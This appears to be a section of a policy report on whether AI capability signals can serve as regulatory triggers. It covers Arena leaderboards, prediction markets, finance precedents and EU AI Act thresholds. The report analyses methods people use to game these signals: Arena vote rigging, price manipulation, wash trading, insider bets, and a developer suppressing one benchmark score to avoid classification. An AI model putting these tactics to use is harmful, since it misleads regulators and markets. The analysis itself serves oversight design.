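Research on copies of Arena's data gives estimates on the same scale. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* found that roughly a thousand votes could alter the ranking if the site had no defences. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) points out that such figures count only comparisons that include the promoted model. When all comparisons are counted, it estimates that the simplest strategy needs over 10,000 votes to raise a low-ranked model one place and over 20,000 to do the same for a high-ranked one. A more efficient strategy needed only hundreds. In one simulation that started from about 1.7 million real votes, this strategy raised a small Microsoft model by 15 places. Many models lower down the list have similar ratings, so gaining 15 places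 there may be easier than gaining one at the top.

Rankings that nobody has manipulated can be just as fragile. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen, Wei and Broderick (2025) found that removing just two votes from a set of about 57,000 Arena votes was enough to change the top-ranked model. Finding those two votes requires the complete data, so the result shows how close the leading models were, not how difficult an attack would be.

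To prevent manipulation, Arena looks for bots and unusual voting patterns, and discards votes when an answer reveals which model wrote it. Arena's developers added more defences with the team behind *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation*, and Min and colleagues had warned Arena about their findings in September 2024. A year later, Arena began to remove votes from people with statistically anomalous choices. It said it was targeting arbitrary voting, so the filter may catch careless visitors more reliably than a careful attacker who votes normally most of the time. In January 2026, Arena started applying its filters more consistently to all votes. The rankings hardly changed, which is mildly reassuring but doesn't rule out false votes that the filters miss.

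No one has publicly confirmed a case of someone profiting in a prediction market by rigging Arena votes. An anonymous internet forum user claimed to have cast automated votes and made at least $10,000 betting on the ranking. Arena replied that its protections would have stopped such an attack, but neither side published enough evidence to settle the matter. The lack of a confirmed case is weak evidence that none has occurred, because neither a successful attacker nor Arena would have much reason to disclose one.

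Trading volume exaggerates what an attacker could earn, because the same contract can change hands many times and profit depends on how many contracts other people will sell at the wrong price. Still, an attacker who bought 20,000 contracts at 30 cents would spend $6,000 and collect $20,000 if the ranking changed. If that took a thousand votes, the profit would be $14 per vote. Kalshi ignores corrections made after a contract expires, so the false votes would only have to go unnoticed until 10 am on settlement day. Exchanges could reduce the incentive by settling contracts on the average rating over two weeks, or by splitting the payout when the leaders are statistically tied.

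### How long does a false price last?

Someone can also trade to move the market price without changing the ranking. An ordinary trader usually loses money this way, because the contract still pays according to the ranking. The strategy makes more sense for someone who would benefit from the price outside the market, such as a developer that wants good publicity or faces a rule based on the price.

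For *Manipulating Political Stock Markets*, the economists Paul Rhode and Koleman Strumpf tested whether they could manipulate prices on the Iowa Electronic Markets, a small real-money exchange, by placing randomly chosen trades during the 2000 US presidential election. Prices moved at first but soon returned close to their earlier levels. For *Information Aggregation and Manipulation in an Experimental Market* (2006), Hanson, Oprea and Porter paid some participants in a laboratory market to push the price up. The other participants knew this and allowed for it, so prices were about as accurate as in markets without manipulators.

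A larger and more recent experiment, Rasooly and Rozzi's *How Manipulable Are Prediction Markets?* (2025), was less encouraging. It shifted prices at random in 817 markets on Manifold, a site that uses play money. The effects faded but were still visible 60 days later. Markets with more traders, more trading or an outside source of probabilities were harder to manipulate. Manifold's users have less to gain from correcting a price than Polymarket's do, so the effects would probably fade sooner in a busy Polymarket contract on the best AI model. They may last that long in neglected markets, such as the one on xAI that had an 84-cent gap between offers.

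Even in a busy market, keeping a price wrong may cost less than obeying a rule. Suppose a duty applies if a contract trades below 60 cents for a week, and the true probability is 40%. A developer that wants to avoid the duty has to buy every contract offered at less than 60 cents. If other traders sell it 500,000 contracts, its expected loss is 20 cents on each, or $100,000. A large AI company could easily spend more than that on compliance. Because selling to the developer is profitable on average, more sellers should arrive as word spreads, but they need cash and time.

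A market can have high volume but few real traders, because some people trade with themselves or with partners to make it look busier. This is called wash trading. *Network-Based Detection of Wash Trading* (Sirolly, Ma, Kanoria and Sethi, 2025) searched Polymarket's records for groups of accounts that traded mostly with one another, and estimates that about a quarter of all volume over three years was probably fake, with a peak near 60% in one week of December 2024. At the time, Polymarket charged no fees on most trades, so faking volume cost almost nothing, and some users hoped that activity would earn them a share of a future digital token.

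The share of fake trading varied greatly by subject and date, so subtracting a quarter from the AI contracts' $202 million in volume wouldn't give a reliable estimate of real trading. Wash trading does strengthen the case for judging a market by how much money it takes to move the price, because wash trades inflate total volume without adding offers that other traders can rely on.

### Insiders

OpenAI dismissed an employee for using confidential company information on prediction markets, according to Briefly's *OpenAI Fires an Employee for Prediction Market Insider Trading*, a repost of a Wired article. The company named neither the person nor the trades. The article also cites an analysis by the financial data firm Unusual Whales, which flagged 77 positions in 60 Polymarket wallets as suspected insider trades on OpenAI events since March 2023. The firm considered each account's age, trading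 history and stake. The largest reported cluster came before OpenAI launched its web browser, when 13 new wallets staked $309,486, an average of nearly $24,000 each, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Fires Employee Over Use of Confidential Data on Prediction Markets*.

Four accounts made over $13,000 by betting that OpenAI would release a model by 13 December 2025, and OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on the 11th. The Information described the trades as suspicious but offered no proof that the account owners worked at OpenAI. The owners could also have acted on rumours of a launch or been lucky.

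Screening for suspicious trades always flags some honest traders. Suppose 100 of 10,000 accounts belong to insiders, and a screen flags 80% of them but also 5% of the others. It will flag 80 insiders and 495 honest traders, so only 14% of the flagged accounts will belong to insiders. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Classifying Insider Trading Risk* (2026) studied 78,496 long-shot bets on Polymarket and classed 556 of 12,355 wallets as potential insiders, including 152 suspicious wallets in military markets. A winning record alone can also mislead, as in the case of a trader whose successful bets on Senate races were questioned by The New York Times. *Onchain data casts doubt on insider-trading theory in NYT's 'suspicious' election betting story* (Abrams, 2026) examined the trader's wider history and found other plausible explanations.

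Kalshi published its first insider case in February 2026. It suspended an editor for the YouTube creator MrBeast and reported them to federal regulators, according to GBH (2026). The editor had traded about $4,000 on markets about MrBeast's videos, with "near-perfect" success at long odds. Kalshi's chief executive argues that transparent trading helps to expose insiders (Stephanie, 2026, *Kalshi CEO says prediction markets can catch insider trading*). Polymarket's main site records its trades on a public blockchain, so outsiders can search for patterns, but a wallet address doesn't reveal its owner's employer. By June 2026, the venues were racing to curb insider trading, according to ABC News' *'Survival is at stake'* (2026). OpenAI forbids staff to use its confidential information for personal gain, including in prediction markets, and The Information reported that more technology companies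 were making sure their stock-trading rules covered such bets.

Arena's private tests create inside information, because the developer and Arena's staff can see an unreleased model's score when traders cannot. The publicly reported OpenAI cases mostly concern launches and other company events, but someone who knew both the launch date and the private score would have most of what they needed to bet on the next month's leader.

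#### Do insiders make prices better?

Some economists, notably Robin Hanson, have argued for letting insiders trade. A market exists to gather information, and an employee who knows the launch date has better information than outsiders. If the employee buys at 40 cents and the price rises to 80, everyone who reads the price is better informed, whatever the employee's motives. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective notes that speculators can also spot insider bets quickly and act on them in real time, although it regards this as a danger in military markets, where an enemy could do the same.

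The objection to insider trading is that insiders' profits come from other traders, who may leave. Suppose a contract pays $1 if an event with a 50% chance happens, and a professional trader stands ready to buy or sell it. If nobody has inside information, the professional can do both at about 50 cents. If 10% of customers are insiders who know the answer, a customer who wants to buy is more likely to be right than wrong, so the professional has to sell at 55 cents and buy at 45 to break even. With 30% insiders, the prices become 65 and 35 cents. Ordinary customers would then pay 65 cents for a contract worth 50 on average, and many would stop trading. As they left, the insiders' share would rise and the gap between the prices would widen further.

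Both effects are real, and which one dominates depends on the question. Many employees know a launch date, and it becomes public within days, so insiders can make the price more accurate before they do much harm. For a question that settles a year ahead, few insiders know anything decisive, and accuracy depends more on outsiders willing to do research. Insiders can also change the outcome, for example by delaying a launch past the deadline they have bet on. A government that wants to know about an unreleased model would do better to require the developer to report it than to wait for an employee to break a contract and bet.

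### Cost, detection and duration

The estimates below are rough, and the cheapest method for each signal is seldom the one that is easiest to catch.

| Signal | Cost of a false reading | Chance of detection | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score | Low for a developer, which controls the training data and often the test setup | Low for public questions, higher when outsiders write new ones | Until someone retests the model |
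| Capability index | Higher, because several scores have to move | Moderate, since one odd result stands out from the rest | Until the index drops or corrects those scores |
| Arena rating, through private variants | Low for a developer with many variants | Low, because outsiders can't count them | Luck fades with fresh votes, but a fit to voters' taste remains |
| Arena rating, through false votes | Hundreds to tens of thousands of votes | Uncertain, because a careful attacker may look normal | Until Arena removes the votes or real ones outnumber them |
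| Prediction-market price | Under $100 in some thin markets, far more in busy ones | The trades are easy to see, the motive is not | Probably hours or days in a busy market, and possibly weeks in a neglected one |
| Trading volume | Almost nothing where there are no fees | Moderate, through patterns between accounts | Permanent in a running total |
| Share price | Very high for a large company | Fairly high, because regulators monitor trading | Usually short, unless investors believe a false claim |
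| Usage figures | The price of a discount or free offer | High if the offer is public | As long as the offer, or longer if customers stay |
| Forecast | Low on an open site with few forecasters | Higher on a panel with known members | Until others revise or the question closes |

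## What happened when financial rules were tied to ratings and prices?

Financial regulators relied on imperfect signals long before AI regulators did. For decades they have based rules on credit ratings, the grades that agencies such as Moody's and Standard & Poor's give to borrowers and their bonds. Economists have also studied what happens when rules depend on share and bond prices, which change much faster than ratings. Finance is the best-documented test of such rules because borrowers eventually repay or default, so researchers can check whether ratings or prices gave better warning of default.

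### Why agencies make ratings slow

Many investment funds may hold only bonds rated above a certain grade, so a downgrade can force them to sell. If the rating agency reversed the downgrade a month later, the funds would have paid needlessly to sell and rebuy the same bonds. *Analyzing the Tradeoff Between Ratings Accuracy and Stability* (Cantor and Mann, 2006) argues that this is why investors, borrowers and regulators want ratings to change only in response to lasting changes in a borrower's financial condition. Moody's, a rating agency with an interest in that conclusion, published the study.

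Rating agencies call their method rating "through the cycle". Altman and Rijken (2005), in *The effects of rating through the cycle on rating stability*, divide it into two parts. The agency first ignores risks that are likely to pass, such as one bad year in a recession. It then changes the rating only after the lasting risk has moved a long way, and at first makes only part of the change. Under the rule that best reproduced Standard & Poor's behaviour, a rating changed once the lasting risk had moved 1.8 notches, and the first step was 70% of the full downgrade or 60% of the full upgrade. A borrower whose condition worsened by three notches would drop about two at first and the rest later.

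Altman and Rijken measured the effect of this caution by comparing Standard & Poor's ratings from 1981 to 2001 with statistical models that predict default from company accounts and share prices. In an average quarter, the agency changed 5.6% of its ratings, while grades based on a one-year model changed for about 40% of companies. The agency's downgrades came nearly seven months later than the model's, and its upgrades more than nine months later.

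The delay made the ratings worse at predicting defaults in the near future. Researchers measure this with an accuracy ratio, which is 0% for a random ranking of borrowers and 100% for a perfect one. Over one year, the agency's ratio was six points lower than the models'. The agency's method lowered it by eight points, and the agency's better information raised it by two. Over six years, the agency's ratio was about one point higher, but that difference is smaller than its standard error.

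Cantor and Mann made a similar comparison with default estimates based on share prices, which they converted into rating grades. Their data covered 2,820 borrowers and 299 defaults between 1999 and 2005.

| | Moody's ratings | Grades based on share prices |
|---|---|---|
| One-year accuracy ratio | Just over 80% | 84.6% |
| Grades unchanged after a year | Just over 78% | 13.7% |
| Changes for every change by Moody's | 1 | 18 |

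They then smoothed the share-price grades by changing a grade only when the latest share price implied one at least a set number of notches away. With a five-notch minimum, the smoothed grades were about as stable as Moody's ratings and slightly less accurate, so the market's advantage in accuracy disappeared once its grades were as stable as a rule would need. At any given level of accuracy, waiting for a large gap produced fewer changes than waiting for a gap to last several months.

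Moody's partly avoids the trade-off between accuracy and stability by publishing warnings alongside its ratings, so a fund can monitor the warnings without having to sell. When Cantor and Mann treated a borrower under review for a downgrade as rated two notches lower, accuracy rose and stability fell only modestly.

Comparisons with bond prices are harder to interpret. GlobalCapital's *Moody's Rebuffs Criticism It Lags The Market* reports on a Moody's study which found that gaps between the agency's ratings and market prices tended to narrow within a year, mostly because the market moved. That fits the view that prices overreact, but it doesn't rule out that a borrower whose bonds fell and recovered was in real danger in between. The 2024 revision of Kiff and Kisser's *Rating Through-the-Cycle* (2018) still describes it as an open question whether stable ratings are less accurate.

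### Mortgage securities in 2007–2009

Those studies cover companies, but the worst rating failures of the financial crisis involved securities built from large pools of home loans, which the agencies graded on the same scale. According to a statement at a hearing of the official US inquiry into the crisis, quoted in HuffPost's *FCIC Testimony*, in 2006 Moody's gave its top grade, triple-A, to 9,029 mortgage securities worth $869 billion, and 83% of them later lost it.

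The agencies had given many of these securities the wrong grade from the start, which was a bigger fault than slowness. They had decades of default records for companies but little experience of how the newer mortgage securities would behave if house prices fell nationwide. They also had a conflict of interest, since the seller of a security usually pays for its rating. The legal notice in Cantor and Mann's study discloses fees from $1,500 to $2.4 million.

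Tying capital rules to ratings made the damage worse. From 2001, US banks needed $4 of capital for every $100 of ordinary home loans they held, but only $1.60 for every $100 of triple-A securities made from such loans. Banks could cut their required capital by 60% by swapping the loans for the securities, and they had little reason to question the grade. If a security was downgraded to double-B, the requirement rose from $1.60 to $16, and banks had to either raise capital when it was hardest to raise or sell into a falling market. Altman and Rijken had warned in March 2005 that rules linked to ratings could force hurried sales and end in a credit crunch.

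According to HousingWire's *Credit ratings agencies a ‘key cause’ of the financial crisis*, a US Senate investigation later reached a similar conclusion. It blamed both the inaccurate triple-A ratings and the mass downgrades that followed, which it said had set off the collapse of the market in mortgage securities. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that major firms and investors had "blindly relied" on the agencies. It also criticised the regulators' own assessments, which did not guarantee an earlier warning because supervisors often kept rating banks as sound until just before they collapsed.

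### What section 939A removed

Congress responded in July 2010 with the Dodd–Frank Act. Section 939A, reprinted in the U.S. Code's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 2B*, gave every federal agency a year to find its rules that required an assessment of creditworthiness or mentioned credit ratings. Each agency then had to replace any reference to ratings, or requirement to rely on them, with its own standard. The Federal Reserve found 46 references, according to UNSW's *Federal Reserve Board Report to Congress on Credit Ratings*. Section 939 removed references to ratings from several statutes.

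The law still allowed agencies to issue ratings, investors to use them, and private contracts to depend on them. International banking standards also kept ratings as a way to set capital requirements, as the law firm Chapman and Cutler notes. But US regulators had to find other methods. The regulator of national banks, for example, now expects a bank to work out for itself whether a bond's issuer has an adequate capacity to meet its commitments.

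Mollengarden's *Credit Ratings, Congress, and Mandatory Self-Reliance* calls this approach "mandatory self-reliance." It removes the official status that made private credit ratings so influential, but it leaves much of the judgement to banks, which benefit when a risky bond passes as safe. Congress had told federal agencies to replace the flawed ratings but had not specified a substitute.

### Bonds that turn into shares

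Some regulators and economists wanted signals that would respond faster than ratings. One proposal was to use contingent convertible bonds, which a bank sells as ordinary debt but which turn into shares if the bank gets into trouble. This reduces what the bank owes without using public money. The contract must specify a trigger, which can be a figure from the bank's accounts or its share price.

Accounting triggers usually depend on the ratio of a bank's capital to its risk-weighted assets. They are hard for traders to manipulate, but banks publish their accounts only every few months, and managers have some control over when losses appear in them. Credit Suisse had issued a related type of bond, which is written off instead of converted. The bank reported a ratio of 14.1% for the end of 2022, about twice the highest trigger on these bonds. Less than three months later, the Swiss authorities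 had to arrange its sale to UBS, yet the accounting trigger never took effect.

Credit Suisse's share price would have given an earlier warning, since it had been falling for two years. But a share price also depends on whether the bond will convert. Suppose a bank has 10 shares and owes $40 on a convertible bond, which converts if the share price is $8 or less. If it doesn't convert, the shareholders own the bank's net assets (its assets minus its other debts) less the $40. If it does, the old and new shareholders split all the net assets.

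| New shares for bondholders | Net assets | Share price without conversion | Share price with conversion | Consistent outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $130 | $9.00 | $6.50 | Both |
| 2 | $108 | $6.80 | $9.00 | Neither |
| 5 | $130 | $9.00 | $8.67 | No conversion |
| 5 | $108 | $6.80 | $7.20 | Conversion |

In the first row, the same bank's shares can have either of two prices. If traders expect no conversion, they will pay $9, which is above the trigger, so the bond doesn't convert. If they expect conversion, they will pay only $6.50, and the bond converts. Bondholders would then receive shares worth $65 in place of a $40 debt, so they would gain from pushing the price down. In the second row, no price is consistent with the conversion rule. At $6.80 the bond has to convert, but conversion would raise the price to $9, which is too high for conversion. The problem disappears in the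 last two rows because five shares at $8 are worth exactly $40, so nobody gains or loses from conversion at the trigger.

*On the Design of Contingent Capital with a Market Trigger* (Sundaresan and Wang, 2015) also shows, in a more general model, that a share-price trigger gives a single equilibrium only if nobody expects conversion to transfer value between shareholders and bondholders. This restriction is a drawback because one purpose of the bonds was to make excessive risk expensive for the people running the bank.

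Pennacchi and Tchistyi (2019) found an error that invalidates Sundaresan and Wang's first theorem, and showed that a single equilibrium can exist when conversion benefits bondholders at shareholders' expense. Their model allows continuous trading, whereas the first row of the table has two possible prices partly because it allows only one moment of trading. The second row's problem remains when conversion favours the existing shareholders.

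*Contingent Capital* (Prescott, 2011) summarises evidence that these problems also arise in experimental markets. There is little evidence from real markets, because nearly all the convertible bonds that banks have issued use accounting triggers, and most also let the regulator step in.

### When officials act on a price

Similar trouble can arise without a special bond. *Market-Based Corrective Actions* (Bond, Goldstein and Prescott, 2009) studied supervisors who watch a bank's share price to decide whether it needs help. Suppose they want to act only if the shares would otherwise be worth less than $50, and acting would add $10 to each share's value.

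1. Traders learn that the bank is in trouble and that its shares would be worth $45 without help.
2. They expect the supervisors to act, so they pay $55.
3. The supervisors see $55, which is also the price of a sounder bank that needs no help.
4. If they do nothing, the shares are worth only $45. Once traders foresee this, the price falls to $45.
5. A price of $45 calls for action, so traders expect help again and the price returns to $55.

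If investors expect a rescue, the price may rise so far that the government sees no need for one. The price then no longer reflects the condition that called for action, even though traders know exactly what that condition is. Goldstein used Citibank as an example in a Knowledge at Wharton article.

The problem depends on the action raising the share price. If supervisors instead force a quick sale of assets to protect depositors, shareholders lose, so a worse bank always has a lower price and supervisors can still use the price as a signal. Some evidence suggests the feedback occurs in practice. Bond and colleagues cite research that found the bonds of weaker banks rose in price after an unexpectedly poor official examination, presumably because investors expected supervisors to step in.

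The most important proposed remedy is for supervisors to collect information of their own. In the example, two banks with the same share price differ by $10 in underlying value, so an independent estimate that is always within $5 can tell them apart. The estimate must be even more accurate to rule out other equilibria in which supervisors intervene too often. Supervisors can also rule these out by watching both share and bond prices or by publishing their estimate, but neither helps if the estimate is poor. Publication might also make banks less willing to share information with supervisors.

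A prediction market on whether supervisors will intervene would work even if the supervisors knew very little. When the shares cost $55, the bank is in trouble if a contract paying $1 on intervention costs nearly $1, and it is sound if the contract costs almost nothing. The intervention would need to be public and easy to verify, and the market would need enough honest trading. Supervisors and their staff would be the obvious insiders.

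Supervisors can prevent trading from breaking down by promising in advance to follow a fixed price rule, but Bond and colleagues prove that they would still make the wrong decision over a range of conditions at least as wide as the effect of their action, or $10 in the example. This result applies to price thresholds, because setting one is a promise of this kind.

Price-based rules can also discourage people from gathering information. Suppose a trader discovers that a bank's shares, priced at $52, are worth $45. Normally the trader could make $7 a share by betting on a fall. But if that selling prompts a rescue that lifts the price to $55, the trader loses $3 a share. *Using Market Prices as a Guide for Government Intervention* (Bond and Goldstein, 2009) shows that this can make prices less informative. Bond and Goldstein's *Government Intervention and Information Aggregation by Prices*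 concludes that governments should limit their transparency in some respects, which complicates the earlier advice to publish.

Under other proposals, policymakers give up some control to keep the price useful. *Selloffs, Bailouts, and Feedback* (2017) argues that a policymaker may benefit from an imperfect intervention process or from leaving the decision to someone with a known bias. *Market Based Mechanisms* (2021) adds that market participants may manipulate a price if they know it will guide policy.

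### Does the comparison hold for AI?

Once a legal duty depends on an AI model's score, companies will want the score to be stable, as bond investors did, and will press its publisher to change it less often. Arena earns money from companies whose models it ranks, much as rating agencies earn money from the borrowers they grade. Triple-A ratings also showed that a familiar label can mislead when applied to a new product. Similarly, a score that works well for chat models may mean something different for agents that work unsupervised for days.

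The feedback problem also affects market signals, but it affects benchmarks much less. Suppose a regulator delays any model that traders give at least a 60% chance of taking first place on Arena that month, and one model would have an 80% chance if released. At a price of 80 cents, the regulator delays the model and it cannot win, so the price is far too high. At 10 cents, the release goes ahead and the price is far too low. No price is right, as in the second row of the table. Traders' expectations that a rule will apply don't change a benchmark score, although a developer may still keep the score low on purpose.

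The case for slow ratings is weaker in AI. A company's finances can worsen and recover, so an agency that waits may avoid a pointless downgrade. The capability of the best AI models has mostly risen, so waiting usually means acting late. If METR's time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will grow more than threefold during a delay as long as Standard & Poor's delay in downgrading. Scores still contain noise worth filtering out, but a filter designed for business cycles would remove too much. AI also has no close equivalent of forced selling, because a duty imposed on one model does not lower the scores of the others.

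The largest difference is that AI capability has no equivalent of a default. Cantor and Mann could compare two rating systems because 299 borrowers failed to pay, and each failure counted against any system that had rated the borrower safe. If Epoch's index and Arena disagree about which of two models is more capable, no later event is certain to settle the question. Trials on real work help, but each covers only some tasks, and a model may have a dangerous ability that nobody ever uses. Researchers can measure how quickly an AI signal moves and how often it reverses, but to check its accuracy they usually have to compare it with another test, which may share its faults.

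## Which AI rules depend on capability signals, and how often are they revised?

The usual trigger in AI law is training compute, the total amount of calculation used to train a model. Training compute contributes to capability but doesn't measure it. Some rules also use benchmarks, usage figures and forecasts, mostly as evidence for an official or a company to weigh. No published AI law or leading company's safety policy takes effect when an arena rating or a market price crosses a threshold.

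| Rule | Signal and threshold | Who measures it | When | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, automatic presumption | Training compute above 10²⁵ operations | The developer | As soon as it knows that training will pass the line | The European Commission |
| EU AI Act, individual designation | No fixed line. Benchmarks, compute, number of users and other criteria | The Commission | At any time | The Commission |
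| California's SB 53 | Training compute above 10²⁶ operations, plus revenue above $500 million for the fullest duties | The developer | Compute during training, revenue for the previous calendar year | The state legislature |
| New York's RAISE Act | Training compute above 10²⁶ operations | The developer | During training | The state legislature |
| US voluntary framework of 2026 | Not public | Not public | Up to 30 days before release | The administration |

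### How the EU classifies models

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk". They must evaluate the models, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, as it stood on 27 July 2026, a model belongs to this group if it has "high-impact capabilities", which should be assessed with technical tools, including benchmarks. The Commission can also add a model to the group by designating it as equivalent, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel.

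In practice, the Act relies mostly on compute to identify models with high-impact capabilities. It presumes that a model has them once its training has used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. Under Article 52, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model passing this threshold, or of learning that it will. Because companies plan training runs in advance, this duty can begin before the model is finished and can be tested.

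A developer can contest the presumption by showing that its model doesn't present a systemic risk, but it must base its argument on the model's capabilities, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). Developers can therefore use benchmark results as evidence. Low scores help their case, so the Commission has good reason to repeat the tests itself.

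The Commission designates individual models using the criteria in Annex XIII, which Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models* reprints. They include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, compute, benchmark results, autonomy, access to tools and the number of registered users. The only number in the list is for usage: the Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once it is available to at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU. Reaching that number meets only one criterion, so it does not classify the model by itself. It also measures reach rather than capability, since 10,000 businesses could sign up for a cheap and mediocre model.

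Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has had enforcement powers to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). Its AI Office sent the first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

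### A line that moves with the best models

The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed" the ones recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. This threshold is relative, so an unchanged model can fall below it as the most advanced models improve.

Epoch AI's capability index shows how quickly that could happen. If the Commission had counted every model within ten points of the leader as one of the most advanced, the cutoff in late October 2026 would have been 159, because the leaders scored 169. Claude Fable 5, released in June, would have qualified with 161.0, but GPT-5.5, released in April, would have narrowly missed the cutoff with 158.6. At the index's recent pace of 14 points a year, a model that tied for the lead at launch would drop out of the group after nearly nine months.

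There is an argument for letting an older model leave the group. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) says the group may change as the technology advances and as society adapts to more capable models. For example, a model is less of a threat to software companies once they have spent a year using it to find and fix the flaws it can exploit. But society doesn't adapt automatically. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon can still do so six months later, and a better model from another company doesn't make it safer. The problem is worst for models whose weights anyone can download, because their developers cannot withdraw them.

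A relative threshold also requires deciding which models belong to the leading group. Taken literally, "match or exceed" might refer only to the best model, but the top scores are too close to identify that model with confidence. Developers' unreleased models complicate the comparison further, because a regulator can compare a new model only with capabilities that someone has recorded.

The 10²⁵ presumption, by contrast, stays fixed while the best models exceed it by a growing margin. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were expected to pass it in the following months. Many of these would be much less capable than the best models, so the presumption would cover models that the definition was not meant to include.

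### Who can move the EU's threshold, and has anyone?

Article 51 requires the Commission to change the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. It can do so without new legislation, through a delegated act, a legal measure that it adopts on its own. The European Parliament and the EU's governments then have three months to object, and either can extend that to six.

The Commission has been slow to use this power, and the 10²⁵ figure dates from 2023. In the summer of 2025 the Commission planned to brief member states on an update, according to MLex, a regulatory news service. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies, and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio was among the experts who supported a revision. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported that an internal note from February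 2026 listed a review of the compute threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year, but listed criteria for systemic risk among the items to put aside. In April 2026, Bertuzzi found that the Commission still hadn't committed to an update.

The EU then amended the AI Act itself with *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published on 24 July, which changed many of the Act's rules, including those on high-risk systems and prohibited practices. However, the list of amendments on artificialintelligenceact.eu skips from Article 50 to Article 56, so the regulation left the classification of general-purpose models unchanged. The consolidated text of 27 July still had the threshold at 10²⁵, although METR's time horizons had grown from a few minutes to many hours since negotiators chose that number.

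### A benchmark test the EU could use

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre has published six studies by outside experts on how to classify models (listed in European Commission, 2025). The studies do not represent the Commission's position. The most relevant, *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025), proposes identifying such capabilities from a weighted score on several benchmarks. It describes this score as potentially more robust than a compute figure, but says the score should be part of a broader assessment and leaves open whether it is suitable for classifying models under Article 51.

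The weights come from principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the combination of scores along which models differ most. An example with more than 30 models and four benchmarks produced the weights below. The last two columns apply them to an invented model:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Weight | Model's result | Weight × result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Academic knowledge and reasoning | 2.60 | 80% | 2.08 |
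| GPQA-diamond | Academic knowledge and reasoning | 3.27 | 60% | 1.96 |
| MATH-level-5 | Competition mathematics | 2.30 | 70% | 1.61 |
| HumanEval | Programming | 1.98 | 90% | 1.78 |

The overall score is the sum of the last column minus a constant of 5.25, which gives this model 2.18. The threshold is the score of a reference model. If the reference is OpenAI's GPT-4o, the threshold is 0.99, and this model would be well above it.

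Hobbhahn and colleagues leave the choice of reference model to the regulator, as a matter of law, policy and risk, because the formula doesn't determine which models are the most advanced. Once the regulator has chosen, the same formula applies to every company, and a developer can check its own position before release.

To save money, the proposal tests models in stages. A model that scores below 65% on MMLU-Pro is exempt without taking the other tests, and there are similar cut-offs of 40% on GPQA-diamond and 45% on MATH-level-5. These numbers are only illustrations, but whatever the cut-offs, a developer could avoid the rule by suppressing only one score. If the developer in the example lowered its MMLU-Pro result from 80% to 64%, its model would be exempt after the first test, even though the full formula would still give 1.77, far above the threshold.

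Hobbhahn and colleagues expect some developers to try this. They argue that a poor public score would damage a developer's reputation, though this would deter developers only on tests that customers still follow. Their other suggestions are stronger. The regulator could keep some questions hidden, forbid training on the test questions, whether to raise or lower scores, and let its own result override the developer's if the same method produced a much higher score.

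The proposal would update the benchmarks, threshold and test instructions every six months. It would drop a benchmark once the three most capable models scored within one percentage point of the maximum. This rule would not remove the 200-question test described earlier, whose faulty answer key limits honest models to 95%, but the regulator could set the maximum lower to allow for such errors. Frequent updates would certainly be necessary, since HumanEval may already have been saturated in May 2025, and the proposed set also included part of SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI abandoned in February 2026.

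Another of the studies, *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, proposes a double trigger that would combine capability scores with tests for specific dangers such as cyberattacks. A third study proposes measuring how many people a model reaches, using a method described in CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk*. Both proposals reflect the difference between general capability and risk, but the Commission's decision to put systemic-risk criteria aside makes early adoption unlikely.

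### When developers have to test

Classification decides who has duties, while the EU's Code of Practice has the more detailed rules on timing. Developers can sign it as a way of showing that they comply with the Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed in 2025, and Meta refused. The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets these deadlines:

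| Task | When |
|---|---|
| Light evaluations, such as automated tests | At trigger points that the company chooses and has to justify |
| Full risk assessment | Before release, and again if the case for accepting the risks has weakened materially |
| Report on the model to the AI Office | By release, or up to 15 business days later if the office agrees and has an interim report |
| Updated report on the company's most capable models | At least every six months, with exceptions |
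| Review of the company's safety framework | Every 12 months after release, or sooner if there is reason to doubt it |

Companies can base the trigger points for light evaluations on elapsed time, training compute, stage of development, number of users, or the computing power and tools available to the model when it runs. Run-time computing power and tools are important because they can raise a model's capability without more training. A company also has to update its report if outsiders' results or better test methods show that its assessment was materially wrong. A new harness that made as much difference as GPT-6 Astra's did on ARC-AGI-3 could well justify reassessing an unchanged model.

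The six-month rule applies only to a developer's own most capable models, regardless of what rival companies have released. A company far behind the frontier therefore has to keep updating the report on its best model, while the leading company can stop updating the report on last year's model. The developer can skip an update if the model, its behaviour and its tools haven't changed, if a more capable model is due in less than a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, one already assessed. A speaker in *The EU Code of Practice* says that a developer releasing large, medium and small versions together has little extra to do for the smaller ones if it can show that the largest is safe and applies similar protections to the others.

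At the growth rate METR measured, the best public models' time horizon would more than triple in the six months between two reports and grow about tenfold in the year between two framework reviews. Most of that growth would come from new models, which need their own assessments before release. The gap between reports matters more for models that a company uses internally for months, because the full assessment is tied mainly to release and only the light evaluations have to continue throughout development.

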